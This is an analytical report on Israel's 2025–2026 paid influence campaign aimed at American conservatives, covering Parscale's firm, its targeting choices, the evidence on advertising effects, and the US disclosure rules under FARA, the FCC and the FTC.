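The wars in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran happened in the same period as the advertising and gave Americans ample reason to change their minds. Israel also raised its budget partly because its popularity was falling, so spending and popularity would have moved in opposite directions even if the advertising had no effect. Much of the decline in the Pew surveys came before Parscale signed his first contract in September 2025.

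In any case, ordinary national polls are too imprecise to detect the effect of a campaign like this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advertisements reached ten million conservatives and led one in a hundred to think better of Israel. That would be 100,000 people, or about 0.04% of American adults.

Pollsters could have tested the effect better by comparing cities if Clock Tower X had advertised heavily in some, chosen at random, and not in others. No source describes such a comparison. The closest was Show Faith by Works' plan to operate in four states, but the firm chose those states for their churches and dropped much of the plan.

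### Experiments on political advertising

Researchers have run tests of this kind on American election advertising, with discouraging results for advertisers. The most relevant recent study is *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (2025), by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues. They studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the vote, they removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group, while the other participants saw their usual advertisements.

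The researchers found no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or how people felt about the candidates. This held for Democrats and Republicans separately. They also found that the presidential campaigns mostly aimed their advertisements at their own supporters, who had little room to become more favourable.

The experiment removed both sides' advertisements at once, so opposing effects could have cancelled out. Israel's campaign faces no opponent buying advertisements on the same scale, although it faces three years of news coverage of the war in Gaza. Its targets might also be easier to persuade than a presidential candidate's, because a conservative with doubts about Israel may have a less settled opinion than a Republican has of Trump.

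*The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020) reports 59 experiments that measured the effect of watching a particular advertisement. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran them during the 2016 presidential campaign with about 34,000 people and 49 real campaign advertisements. They randomly assigned participants to watch either political advertisements or a car insurance commercial, then asked them about the candidates.

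On average, the political advertisements moved viewers' opinion of the candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in twenty moving up or down a single step. The effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish from zero. Attack advertisements did about as well as positive ones, and Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly. The conditions favoured the advertiser, because participants were shown the video and answered questions soon afterwards. The effect will probably be smaller for someone who scrolls past a clip on a phone and answers a poll two months later.

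A small effect can be worth buying if it is cheap enough, so it makes sense to want a cost per converted voice. But small effects are hard to measure. If Starboard polled 1,000 people who had received its content and 1,000 who had not, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 percentage points either way. The two-point effect in the invented example could easily be due to chance, and so could the $25 figure calculated from it.

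To reduce the margin of error to one point, Starboard would need about 19,000 people in each group. At an illustrative $5 per completed survey, that would cost about $190,000, nearly two fifths of the budget. Polling the same people before and after the trial would reduce the number needed, if enough of them answered twice.

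## Why the campaign chose conservative audiences

Israel's contractors concentrated on churchgoers, Breitbart readers and Trump supporters at a time when Democrats disliked Israel far more than Republicans did. Israel may have been trying to keep supporters it had long relied on, or it may have wanted influence with the voters Trump's government listens to. Republican contractors may also have sold Israel access to the audiences they already had. All three explanations could be true, but they predict different things about which conservatives Israel would pay to reach and when.

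### Falling support among younger Republicans

Pew Research Center's *Negative views of Israel, Netanyahu continue to rise among Americans* (2026) reports a survey of 3,507 adults from late March, about a month into the war with Iran. Republicans, including independents who lean towards the party, still viewed Israel favourably by 58% to 41%, while 80% of Democrats and independents who lean Democratic viewed it unfavourably. Large majorities of Republicans aged 50 and over viewed Israel favourably, but 57% of those aged 18 to 49 viewed it unfavourably.

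| Group | Unfavourable, 2025 | Unfavourable, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 53% | 60% | +7 points |
| Democrats and leaners | 69% | 80% | +11 points |
| Republicans and leaners aged 18 to 49 | 50% | 57% | +7 points |

Israel was losing support fastest among Democrats, while its support among younger Republicans was falling at the same pace as in the country as a whole. But it still had more support to protect among younger Republicans, about four in ten of whom viewed it favourably, roughly twice the share of Democrats.

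The seven-point rise comes from only part of the sample, so its exact size is uncertain, but it continues an older trend. The Quincy Institute notes that favourable views among Republicans under 50 fell by 15 points in the three years to March 2025. In the 2026 survey, 43% of younger Republicans called the conflict between Israel and Hamas personally important, compared with 69% of older Republicans. People with little interest in a conflict may be easier to persuade, but it is harder to get their attention.

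White evangelicals remained among Israel's warmest supporters. Pew Research Center found that 65% viewed it favourably, about the same as Jewish Americans (64%) and far more than other white Protestants (39%), Catholics (35%) or Black Protestants (33%). Younger evangelicals were less supportive than older ones. In a December 2025 Marquette University survey cited by the Quincy Institute, 39% of evangelicals aged 18 to 29 supported Israel, compared with 70% of those over 60. Chad Schnitger, who planned the advertising to churchgoers, told the institute that his work was like politics, where "you shore up your base".

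In late 2025, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told evangelical leaders in Florida that Israel was fighting for hearts and minds, "especially on the conservative wing of the United States". Jon Hoffman of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, visited Israel around the same time. He said officials there had always counted on the American right and "never really had any plan for what to do if that fell through".

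### Charlie Kirk's letter

Charlie Kirk, who co-founded the conservative student organisation Turning Point USA, warned Netanyahu in a letter dated 2 May 2025 that Israel was "losing support even in conservative circles" and that "this should be a 5 alarm fire", according to JTA's *Before his death, Charlie Kirk told Netanyahu*. The New York Post published the letter after Kirk's murder. A Quinnipiac University poll in June 2025 found that Republicans' sympathy for Israelis had dropped by 14 points in a year.

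Kirk made seven proposals:

- a rapid-response media team
- a group of experts to check facts
- an "Israel Truth Network" website
- an American speaking tour by released hostages
- a publicity campaign built on interviews with Israelis
- more effort to explain the threat from Iran
- marketing Israel like a political candidate

He did not suggest paying conservative media, at least in JTA's summary, but his last proposal describes the kind of work Parscale did for a living.

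The Jerusalem Post reported that the government was carrying out some of the proposals in Kirk's letter, including the rapid-response team and a central website of facts. But the letter cannot have started the wider campaign, because Israel had already raised its public diplomacy budget to 545 million shekels in late 2024, and Parscale made his pitch to officials around the same time. The letter is more useful as independent evidence that Israel's problem was real, since Kirk strongly supported Israel and heard young conservatives' questions about it at campus events that drew thousands of students.

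### Influence with Trump's party

Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress when Israel hired Parscale. The Foreign Ministry was considering the party's direction by June 2025, when it commissioned the trip for 16 young influencers. In a procurement document that the Quincy Institute found, the ministry noted the rise of the "America First and MAGA" movement and called it "vital for Israel that this movement adopts a pro-Israel stance". In the same passage, it said that support for Israel among conservatives was falling in every age group.

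That month the ministry also awarded $120,000 to the Orthodox Jewish Chamber of Commerce for a delegation of "opinion leaders and influencers in the conservative media". In August the organisation held a gala for American journalists, including Newsmax chief executive Chris Ruddy, where Netanyahu told them, "Now we have an army."

Israel chose a different audience when Joe Biden was president. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Stoic, an Israeli political consulting firm, was linked to websites that covertly targeted mostly younger, progressive Americans. According to the New York Times, Israel's Diaspora Affairs Ministry was paying Stoic $2 million to influence Democratic members of Congress. The minister, Amichai Chikli, denied it.

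The shift from Democrats to Republicans is consistent with Israel targeting the party in power in Washington. Falling support alone explains the shift less well, because Democrats continued to turn against Israel faster than younger Republicans did, though Israel may have decided that most Democrats could no longer be won over. Two campaigns are too few to show which explanation is right, and the minister responsible for one of them denied it.

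### The dispute over the Iran deal

In July 2026, influence over Trump's government became the subject of a public dispute. A Foreign Ministry official told Time that Parscale's campaign, officially meant to combat antisemitism, also aimed to stop young conservatives from drifting away from Israel. Parscale acknowledged that aim, according to Ynet.

Time, as quoted by Common Dreams, also reported that a Trump administration official believed Parscale was behind an operation to undermine the president's efforts to end the war with Iran. People familiar with Parscale's campaign said conservative influencers received suggested wording through private group chats. This method could have produced the nearly identical posts against the ceasefire deal of 17 June, but influencers also copy one another without being paid.

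Parscale denied any such operation. He also told the Wall Street Journal that he did not hire influencers for Israel, although Ynetnews noted that he is an investor in Influentable, which pays influencers for posts. His statement conflicts with Time's sources unless another company did the hiring. Eyal Yakoby, an influencer named in Time's report, said he was paid to combat antisemitism online and never to promote views he did not already hold.

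Vance discussed the story on Joe Rogan's podcast on 15 July, citing the Time article but not naming Parscale. Jewish Insider's *Vance alleges Israeli influence campaigns ‘manipulating’ American opinion on Iran war* (2026) reported his view that it was natural for Israel to try to persuade Americans, as Qatar and Russia do, but he objected when such campaigns "actually affect American political judgment". He also claimed to know "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that some people in the Israeli system were trying to prolong the war indefinitely.

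Parscale told the Washington Examiner that there was not "a single shred of evidence" that he had acted against the administration. The newspaper noted that his firm had registered months before the war began. That makes it very unlikely that Israel first hired him to oppose a deal with Iran, but his instructions could have changed later. The order that tripled his monthly rate is dated 15 days before the deal.

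The campaign had earlier supported Trump's policy on Iran. The Quincy Institute quotes an April video, sent out in the text messages, which told Americans that the decision to attack "wasn't about Israel. It was about our safety." The campaign could still have opposed the peace in June, since Israel's government favoured the war and disliked the peace.

Conservatives would have criticised the deal without being paid. On the day of the agreement, Axios' *MAGA hawk mutiny deepens Trump's isolation on Iran* (2026) described an open revolt by hawkish Trump allies who saw the concessions as a betrayal of Israel. Reuters (2026) reported that critics in both countries faulted the deal for leaving Iran's missile programme in place and offering no clear path to dismantling its nuclear facilities. Republican attacks on Vance over Israel began earlier and first peaked in the autumn of 2025, according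 to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Vance also had a reason to blame someone else, because he had led the talks with Iran until shortly before the interview. Fair Observer's *For JD Vance, Blaming Israel Is Easier Than Admitting Iran Won* (2026), an opinion article, suggested that he might be using Israel as a scapegoat for a failing policy. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman and fierce critic of Israel, suggested to the Washington Examiner that Vance was thinking of the 2028 presidential election.

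Vance may have seen intelligence that supports his claim, but he has not published any, and the published accounts do not identify a payment for a post against the deal. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Israel used Parscale to change American policy. It is better evidence that conservative influencers are worth courting, since a senior official followed their posts closely enough to notice repeated wording and the vice president responded publicly.

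### What Parscale had to sell

Parscale flew to Israel in late 2024 and told officials that companies he had built and invested in were "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" for fighting misinformation and hatred of Jews, according to a Journal report cited by Ynetnews. His claim is hard to test because he did not say what he was measuring. He did not join Salem until January 2025, so he was presumably talking mainly about his other businesses.

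The Foreign Ministry official told Time that Parscale presented himself as uniquely placed to reach young conservatives because of his work for Trump and his familiarity with the MAGA movement. So he was telling Israel that this audience mattered while also selling access to it. The Intercept (2026) found that about $13 million of the money his firm later received went to Republican digital firms and other allies. These firms can aim advertisements at anyone, but their contacts and experience are mostly on the right.

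However, Israel also paid to reach American conservatives without using Republican contractors. From June to December 2025 it paid more than $300,000 to Sar-El Media, which represents the Trinity Broadcasting Network in Israel, to produce and promote the television programme *Insights*. The Quincy Institute describes Trinity as the largest evangelical television network in the world. In September 2025 Israel paid $700,000 to Eagles' Wings, an evangelical ministry in New York, for festivals, advocacy events and trips to Israel. The contract's stated aim was to keep churchgoers from adopting "anti-Israeli positions".

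The Foreign Ministry had also stated in writing its interest in the MAGA movement two months before Parscale drafted his first contract. He had made his pitch even earlier, so he may have influenced the ministry's thinking, but he was far from its only adviser, since the team that designed the new public diplomacy programme in late 2024 consulted 800 people. Parscale's influence is easier to see in how he spent the money, especially in the purchase from his own employer.

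### Generation Z and talk radio

Parscale's first contract reserved 80% of his firm's content for Generation Z. According to Truthout's *Israel Has a New $6M Plan to Flood Gen Z Platforms*, that clause names TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, podcasts, and other digital and broadcast outlets. It doesn't specify a political party. Yet the same contract included the promise about Salem, whose digital audience is mostly 65 or older.

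The emphasis on social media matches Netanyahu's view of the problem. When he met influencers in September 2025, one asked how Israel could win back support. "We have to fight back. How do we fight back? Our influencers," he replied, according to The Forward. He also hoped that a group of American investors would buy TikTok, saying the sale "could be consequential". In May 2026 he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the fall in American support "correlates almost 100% with the geometric rise of social media".

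That correlation is weak evidence that social media caused the fall in favourable views of Israel. Social media were already part of daily life for most Americans in 2022, when 55% of Americans viewed Israel favourably, and the steep fall came later, during the wars. If social media were the main cause, that would be a reason to advertise on TikTok rather than talk radio.

The Salem promise did not strictly contradict the Generation Z target. The 80% applied to content, not to spending or the people reached, so at 100 original pieces a month, 80 had to be for young people and 20 could be for anyone else. Older viewers could also count toward the firm's separate target of 50 million monthly impressions, even when they watched videos made for young people.

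Advertising at Salem would do little to win back young conservatives. Israel may have wanted to keep the loyalty of older voters, who turn out in large numbers in Republican primaries. The simplest explanation for choosing Salem is that Parscale worked there. But the known purchase was too small to reveal much about the strategy behind the rest of the spending.

The campaign may not have kept to its target. The order that Clock Tower X filed in June 2026, worth about two thirds of the total, mentions no age group. Some of the text messages reached people who were not obviously young or conservative, including Beth Surdut, a Jewish artist who told the Journal about her exchange.

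### Work aimed at liberals

Israel's image was worst among Democrats, so a campaign meant only to repair the worst damage should have spent heavily on them. Israel did hire a Democratic firm, SKDK, under a $600,000 agreement signed in April 2025. The agreement covered media outreach, a network of influencers and a "bot-based program" to spread pro-Israel messages on social media. The staff on the account included Bill Knapp, a former media adviser to Barack Obama.

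Shaw (2025), in *Following Sludge Report, SKDK Says It's Dropping Its Israel Contract*, reported that SKDK stopped work on 31 August, seven months early. SKDK announced this the day after his outlet, Sludge, revealed the bot plan, and said only that the work had "run its course". Its parent company, Stagwell, said none of its agencies had planned or performed any bot work. If SKDK's date is right, it stopped more than two weeks before the report appeared, so the bad publicity cannot have been the reason. Israel had paid it just $150,000.

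By April 2025, Israel had hired firms from both parties. The Quincy Institute dates its hiring of Targeted Communications Global, a Republican firm, to March, a month before its agreement with SKDK, a Democratic sister company at Stagwell. Parscale drafted his first contract days before SKDK stopped working for Israel, so his firm, Clock Tower X, may have been SKDK's replacement. By the autumn, SKDK was gone and Israel had signed a far larger contract with Parscale.

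| Contractor | Amount | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Clock Tower X | $46.5 million | Generation Z in the first contract, none named in June 2026 |
| Targeted Communications Global | $9.9 million received | mainly users of X and YouTube, with two conservative sites |
| Show Faith by Works | $3.3 million | Christians in four states |
| Piro | $1 million | "General Public" |
| SKDK | $600,000, of which $150,000 paid | not stated, probably Democrats |
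| Yoav Davis | $161,500 received | the left, according to the Journal |

The three contractors with Republican or conservative leadership account for almost $60 million, while the contracts with SKDK and Davis come to less than $800,000. These figures reflect who was hired more than who saw the campaign, because much of the $60 million was spent on platforms that people of all political views use.

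Piro's work is only weak evidence that the campaign also sought liberal audiences. The New York company took on a $900,000 video pilot in April 2026, and The Jerusalem Post found a further $100,000 order from July for "fact-based" content. Both came after Israel's break with SKDK, so Israel had not confined itself to Republican firms. But Piro's stated audience is the general public, and the published terms do not single out liberals. Davis's work is a clearer case, since the Journal counted it among the efforts aimed at the left. He has promoted Israel as a safe place for gay people in a video from Jerusalem's Pride parade.

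Israel has planned for a wider range of audiences than these sums suggest. According to The Jerusalem Post, it plans new websites for liberals, Latinos, African Americans and Jewish Americans, as well as for evangelicals and students. The Justice Department's register leaves out most of the work among Democrats that American supporters of Israel fund themselves. SKDK, for example, continued to run the 10/7 Project, which American Jewish organisations set up to promote bipartisan support for Israel. The Israeli government may have felt less need to pay for work that its American allies were already doing.

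### The defenders' case

Israel's allies say the campaign is a necessary response to campaigns by Iran and the pro-Palestinian movement, according to Ynetnews. Parscale made a narrower argument to the Washington Examiner, denying that he was running a "foreign influence campaign" and saying his firm was addressing "demonstrably false claims by Iran". Netanyahu has portrayed Israel as badly outmatched, telling *60 Minutes* that it was fighting the equivalent of an F-35 with "Polish cavalry".

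Israel has well-funded competitors. The Quincy Institute found that people registered to represent Qatari interests gave $4.1 million to American election campaigns between 2023 and 2025. But Israel has spent more than $1 billion on public diplomacy worldwide since October 2023, so it is hard to describe it as outmatched. A full comparison with Iran is impossible because covert Iranian operations would not appear on an American register.

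The need to answer opponents is a reason to campaign in the United States, but it doesn't explain the focus on conservatives. The pro-Palestinian movement is strongest on the left, where Israel's contractors have spent the least. Defenders of the campaign could reply that the movement's arguments are now reaching young Republicans too. Jonathan Brenneman, a Palestinian-American Christian activist interviewed by the Quincy Institute, says the destruction in Gaza has moved some young Christians. But correcting false claims by Iran would not answer many of Israel's critics on the right, such as Tucker Carlson, who start from the principle of "America First" and ask why the United States should fight or pay for another country's wars.

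## What audiences were told about who paid

American law lets a foreign government appeal to voters in the language of "America First", provided its agents disclose whom they work for. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) doesn't restrict the content of the message but protects the audience by requiring a short label. Whether Americans noticed a label depended heavily on which of Israel's placements they saw.

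### The required label

Registered agents must put a "conspicuous statement" on anything they distribute for a foreign client. According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the statement begins "This material is distributed by [agent's name] on behalf of [client's name]." A second sentence directs readers to the department for additional information.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, agents must label material "conspicuously" at its beginning. Someone must read the label aloud before a radio message, and in a video it must stay on screen long enough to read. These instructions suit pamphlets and films better than the internet. The department still asks for copies of web broadcasts on DVD, and its guidance does not explain what counts as the beginning of a website.

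Agents must also file a copy of the material within 48 hours of sending it out, or monthly for broadcasts and videos. A wilful violation of FARA is punishable by up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Omitting the label is a lesser offence, punishable by up to six months in prison and a $5,000 fine.

### An email and its receipt stamp

Clock Tower X (2026) filed an email headed "This is how we keep America safe", which went out at 8:24 p.m. on 22 April. The 48-hour period ended on the evening of 24 April. The Justice Department's stamp on the copy is dated the morning of 2 June, 41 days after the email went out. Articles from two of the firm's websites, printed out on 12 May, have stamps from the same morning.

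The stamps do not prove that the firm missed the deadline. Someone printed the email at 9:36 the morning after it went out, early enough to file it on time. The stamps on the two web articles are two seconds apart, which may mean that the department processed a backlog or that the firm saved up its files and sent them together. If the stamp marks when the firm filed the email, the filing was more than five weeks late.

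Few people check a government register after opening an email, so prompt filing would have made little difference to the recipients. It matters more to reporters and Israel's opponents, who need the filed copies quickly to answer a campaign while it is still running.

### What people saw

| Placement | What the audience saw first | Where Israel's name appeared |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong allies. Safer America." advertisement | the slogan | in a line on the advertisement |
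| Breitbart and Daily Caller advertisements | unknown, as the buyer filed no copies | unknown |
| Email of 22 April | a sender called "The Truth about Iran" | inside the email |
| Fact Signal article | a "Global Intelligence Hub" | at the foot of the page |
| Influencer's post | the influencer's own account | nowhere, according to Israel's critics |
| Salem host's opinion | a familiar presenter | no label, and no known payment to the host |

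The "Strong allies" advertisement was the most open of these because it included its own disclosure. But a full label from Clock Tower X is 27 words long and the slogan is four, so someone scrolling past on a phone would be far more likely to read the slogan.

A label on the Breitbart and Daily Caller advertisements might not have helped readers much in understanding who paid. A label has to name the client, and one copied from Targeted Communications Global's original registration would have named the Ministry of Tourism, suggesting a holiday campaign. One copied from the corrected version would have named LAPAM, which means little to most Americans. Clock Tower X uses a clearer name, "the State of Israel".

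The disclosure appears on both pages of the printed email. The second instance, in capitals, seems to be part of a still from the video the email promoted. A recipient who opened the message had a fair chance of seeing who was behind it. But people use the sender's name and subject line to decide whether to open an email, and neither mentioned Israel. FARA would not have stopped the firm from using "State of Israel" as the sender's name.

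The firm's websites put the label in different places. On Fact Signal, it is on the last of seven printed pages, below the footnotes, the links to eight sister sites and the copyright notice. That position is hard to reconcile with a rule that the label appear at the beginning. On Culturavia, which covers cultural and religious ties, the label is near the start of the printed article.

The footer of Fact Signal also lists "Friends for Peace", the group the text message senders said they belonged to. A suspicious recipient who traced the name to that page could have found Israel's name below it. A chatbot user has a harder time learning who paid, because the chatbot can repeat an argument from one of these sites without the site's label. If the chatbot provides a link, the user sees the disclosure only after opening it and, on a site like Fact Signal, scrolling to the bottom.

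Listeners to a Salem host would not expect a label on the host's own opinion, and FARA does not require one from a presenter who is not acting for Israel. The promise to integrate Israel's messages into Salem's output complicates this. The American Conservative contrasted that promise with the usual practice, in which foreign governments pay for "clearly marked advertorials, sponsored content, or explicitly identified partnerships". A talking point passed to a willing host would carry no such label, though there is no evidence that Parscale's firm gave any host a talking point.

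A guest Targeted Communications Global pitched to Fox News would also have appeared without a FARA label, because the channel, not the firm, made the programme. Viewers would have depended on the presenter to tell them who had arranged the booking.

### Whether this counts as openness

Parscale defends his firm by saying that it discloses its work and obeys the law. The Washington Examiner criticised the websites but found a disclosure on all 11 of them, and credited the campaign with a "relatively high degree of transparency" by the standards of foreign agents. It contrasted the firm with agents who never register and with the front groups that China is accused of using.

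Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a consumer and government ethics group, told the newspaper that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity". He objected in particular to the attempt to shape search results and to what he called secretive work through influencers.

Parscale has the stronger case on registration, since advertising for a foreign government is legal and his firm registered and labelled its sites. But each site has its own name and is presented as a separate project, with their shared sponsor named in the small print. This disclosure works for readers who are already suspicious, but most visitors to a fact-checking site have no reason to check the footer for a foreign government sponsor.

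The defence also applies only to material that the firm labels and files, so it does not address Holman's complaint about influencers, whose posts may carry no disclosure.

### The rule for radio and television

Broadcasters have had separate duties since 2022 under a rule from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations. The rule first applied to leased airtime, which an outsider buys and fills with its own programme. If a foreign government is behind the programme, the station must say so on air.

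In June 2024 the FCC extended the rule to political issue advertisements and paid public service announcements. It left out advertisements for ordinary goods and services, and those placed by candidates. The law firm Wiley explains in *FCC Further Delays* (2026) that the disclosure must name the sponsor and the country, although a FARA label is enough if it identifies the country.

The 2024 version also requires stations to check who is buying. Flick's *FCC Foreign Sponsorship Rule in Effect on June 7* describes two ways to do this. The station and the buyer can both sign certifications, or the buyer can supply screenshots of its searches of the Justice Department's FARA site and the FCC's list of foreign media outlets. A search for Clock Tower X on the FARA site would bring up its registration for Israel.

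Broadcasters sued over the FCC's foreign sponsorship rule. The National Association of Broadcasters argued in its *Initial Brief of Petitioner* (2024) that the FCC had no evidence of a foreign government sponsoring any broadcast advertising, and that the rule violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in August 2025, according to Foretek's *DC Circ. Upholds FCC's Foreign Sponsorship Rule* (2025).

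The regulator has since given the broadcasters much of what they wanted. After two postponements, the FCC (2026) announced on 26 May that the new checks would apply to leases from 7 June but would be suspended for up to two years for advertisements. It said it needed time to weigh the costs, and noted that the record contained no examples of the advertisements the rule covers. A station that knows a foreign government supplied such an advertisement must still say so on air.

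Two days after that notice, The Intercept reported that Clock Tower X had bought advertising from Salem. The report doesn't necessarily contradict the FCC, because Salem and Parscale both describe the purchase as online advertising. The rule covers only what stations broadcast, so even though Salem is a radio company, it doesn't apply to a banner on Townhall, an email to Salem's subscribers or a commercial that runs only in a podcast.

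The on-air requirement for issue advertisements also took effect only on 7 June, after Clock Tower X had made the known payments. If any of the money did buy radio spots, the older, more general sponsorship rules would have applied. Those rules require stations to use reasonable diligence to find out who is paying and to identify the sponsor.

A spot that ran on a Salem station after 7 June would be a different matter, though none has come to light. "Strong allies. Safer America." looks like issue advertising, and Salem could hardly claim not to know the sponsor, since its own chief strategy officer headed the firm buying the space.

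### Paid posts and the endorsement rules

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has the best-known rules on influencers. Under its endorsement guides, last revised in 2023, people who endorse a product for pay should disclose the connection clearly, where followers will notice it. In the guides, "product" also covers services, brands, companies and industries.

The FTC regulates commerce and has generally left political speech alone. Its guides on disclosing paid endorsements would therefore probably not cover a paid post defending Israel's conduct in Gaza, though they would cover one recommending a hotel in Jerusalem.

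FARA is therefore the main source of any duty to disclose payment for a political post, but it applies only if the influencer is an agent or if an agent such as Bridges Partners distributes the post. On 12 November 2025, the Quincy Institute and Public Citizen asked the Justice Department to act on that basis. Their letter, *FARA Complaint Alleges U.S-Based Social Media Influencers Are Acting as Agents* (Public Citizen, 2025), concerned the 14 to 18 people they believed were working on the Esther Project.

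They argued that the influencers were taking money and direction from Israel to sway American opinion, so each of them should have registered. Only the firm's co-owner, Uri Steinberg, was registered on the contract. In the letter, they asked the department to make the firm amend its filings and disclose the influencers' names, addresses and contracts.

Responsible Statecraft's *DOJ asked to reveal names of Israeli influencers in US* reported that no influencer appeared to have publicly acknowledged the work, after what it described as five months of posting. However, neither the article nor the letter identifies a post. The complainants inferred the posting from the firm's plans and invoices. Reporters have since traced payments from the firm to individuals, but those payments were for consulting.

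Whether an influencer had to register would depend on what that person knew and agreed to do. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute told the magazine that it was hard to see why influencers would be exempt if they were knowingly taking Israeli money to make content for Israel. Someone who advised Bridges Partners and then posted independently would have a better defence than someone who published an approved script. The contracts would show which arrangement an influencer had, so the request to disclose them was sensible even though the evidence of a violation was incomplete.

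The complaint might not have covered every paid influencer. Responsible Statecraft noted that Israel had hired another firm, Genesis 21 Consulting, in August 2025 for work that included "influencer outreach". Show Faith by Works had also planned to hire influencers "in exchange for favorable coverage". Israel's Foreign Ministry told Haaretz that claims of an agreement with Show Faith by Works on geofencing and influencer payments were false, but its denial did not cover the Esther Project.

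The Justice Department does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly. The lack of a public answer is weak evidence of inaction, because the department treats investigations as confidential and gives no updates on tips. It can also send a letter of inquiry to someone who may need to register without announcing it.

### Bondi's memo

The Justice Department had lowered the priority of FARA cases before Parscale signed his first contract. On 5 February 2025, her first day as attorney general, Pam Bondi limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She also disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had supplied many of the cases. *Foreign Interests Are Paying Millions to a Trump-Linked Lobbying Firm* (Moore, 2026) notes that Bondi had once represented foreign interests herself. A 2019 filing listed her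 among the staff representing Qatar's embassy.

King & Spalding's *Trump's DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) pointed out that, read literally, the memo might exclude influence operations from prosecution altogether, because traditional espionage takes information out of a country while an influence campaign brings it in. On that reading, an influencer who secretly took money from Israel would face little risk of criminal prosecution.

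Prosecutors read the memo less literally. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) found that most cases already under way had continued. Prosecutors cited the memo when they dropped the foreign agent charges against Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman accused of taking bribes to favour Azerbaijan. But they continued to prosecute Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst accused of working secretly for South Korea, partly through articles and media appearances.

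Terry's case is the closest to Israel's, because she argued that prosecutors had unfairly singled her out over work for an ally. The Justice Department replied that FARA covers work for any undisclosed foreign client, not only for adversaries. It later deferred her prosecution, according to FARA.us, a website that tracks the law. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted former congressman David Rivera of failing to register over work linked to Venezuela. Both prosecutions began before Bondi took office, so they are weak evidence of whether her department would have started a similar case.

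The memo also left civil enforcement in place and made it the FARA Unit's focus. The department can ask a court to order someone to register or to correct a deficient filing. The two groups had requested something close to this from Bridges Partners, so Bondi's policy did not prevent the department from seeking it.

### Washington's later moves

Congress's attention to foreign influence has been on nonprofits and China, not Israel's contractors. JD Supra (2026) described a February 2026 House hearing at which witnesses called for stronger enforcement of FARA against nonprofits to curb Chinese influence. The FRONT Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require some tax-exempt groups to register if they take money from a "foreign country of concern", a label that American laws normally reserve for adversaries. President Trump's September 2025 directive on FARA was aimed at groups suspected of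 supporting political violence rather than at Israel's contractors.

The Justice Department took a tougher tone after Todd Blanche replaced Bondi in August 2026. On 16 September it issued a public reminder of the penalties for unregistered agents. The law firm Wiley, in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, quoted the department's warning about "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding" and thought more enforcement might follow. That description would fit an influencer who concealed a payment from Israel better than it fits Clock Tower X, which is registered. There is no public sign that the department has taken action against anyone in the Israeli campaign.

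The Justice Department also announced in August that it was considering a final rule that would adopt many of the changes to FARA regulations it had proposed in January 2025, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The department promised "requested clarity on labeling digital media" and broader exemptions for companies and law firms, but gave no publication date. If the final rule requires a disclosure at the top of every web page, Fact Signal will have to move its label up from the footer.
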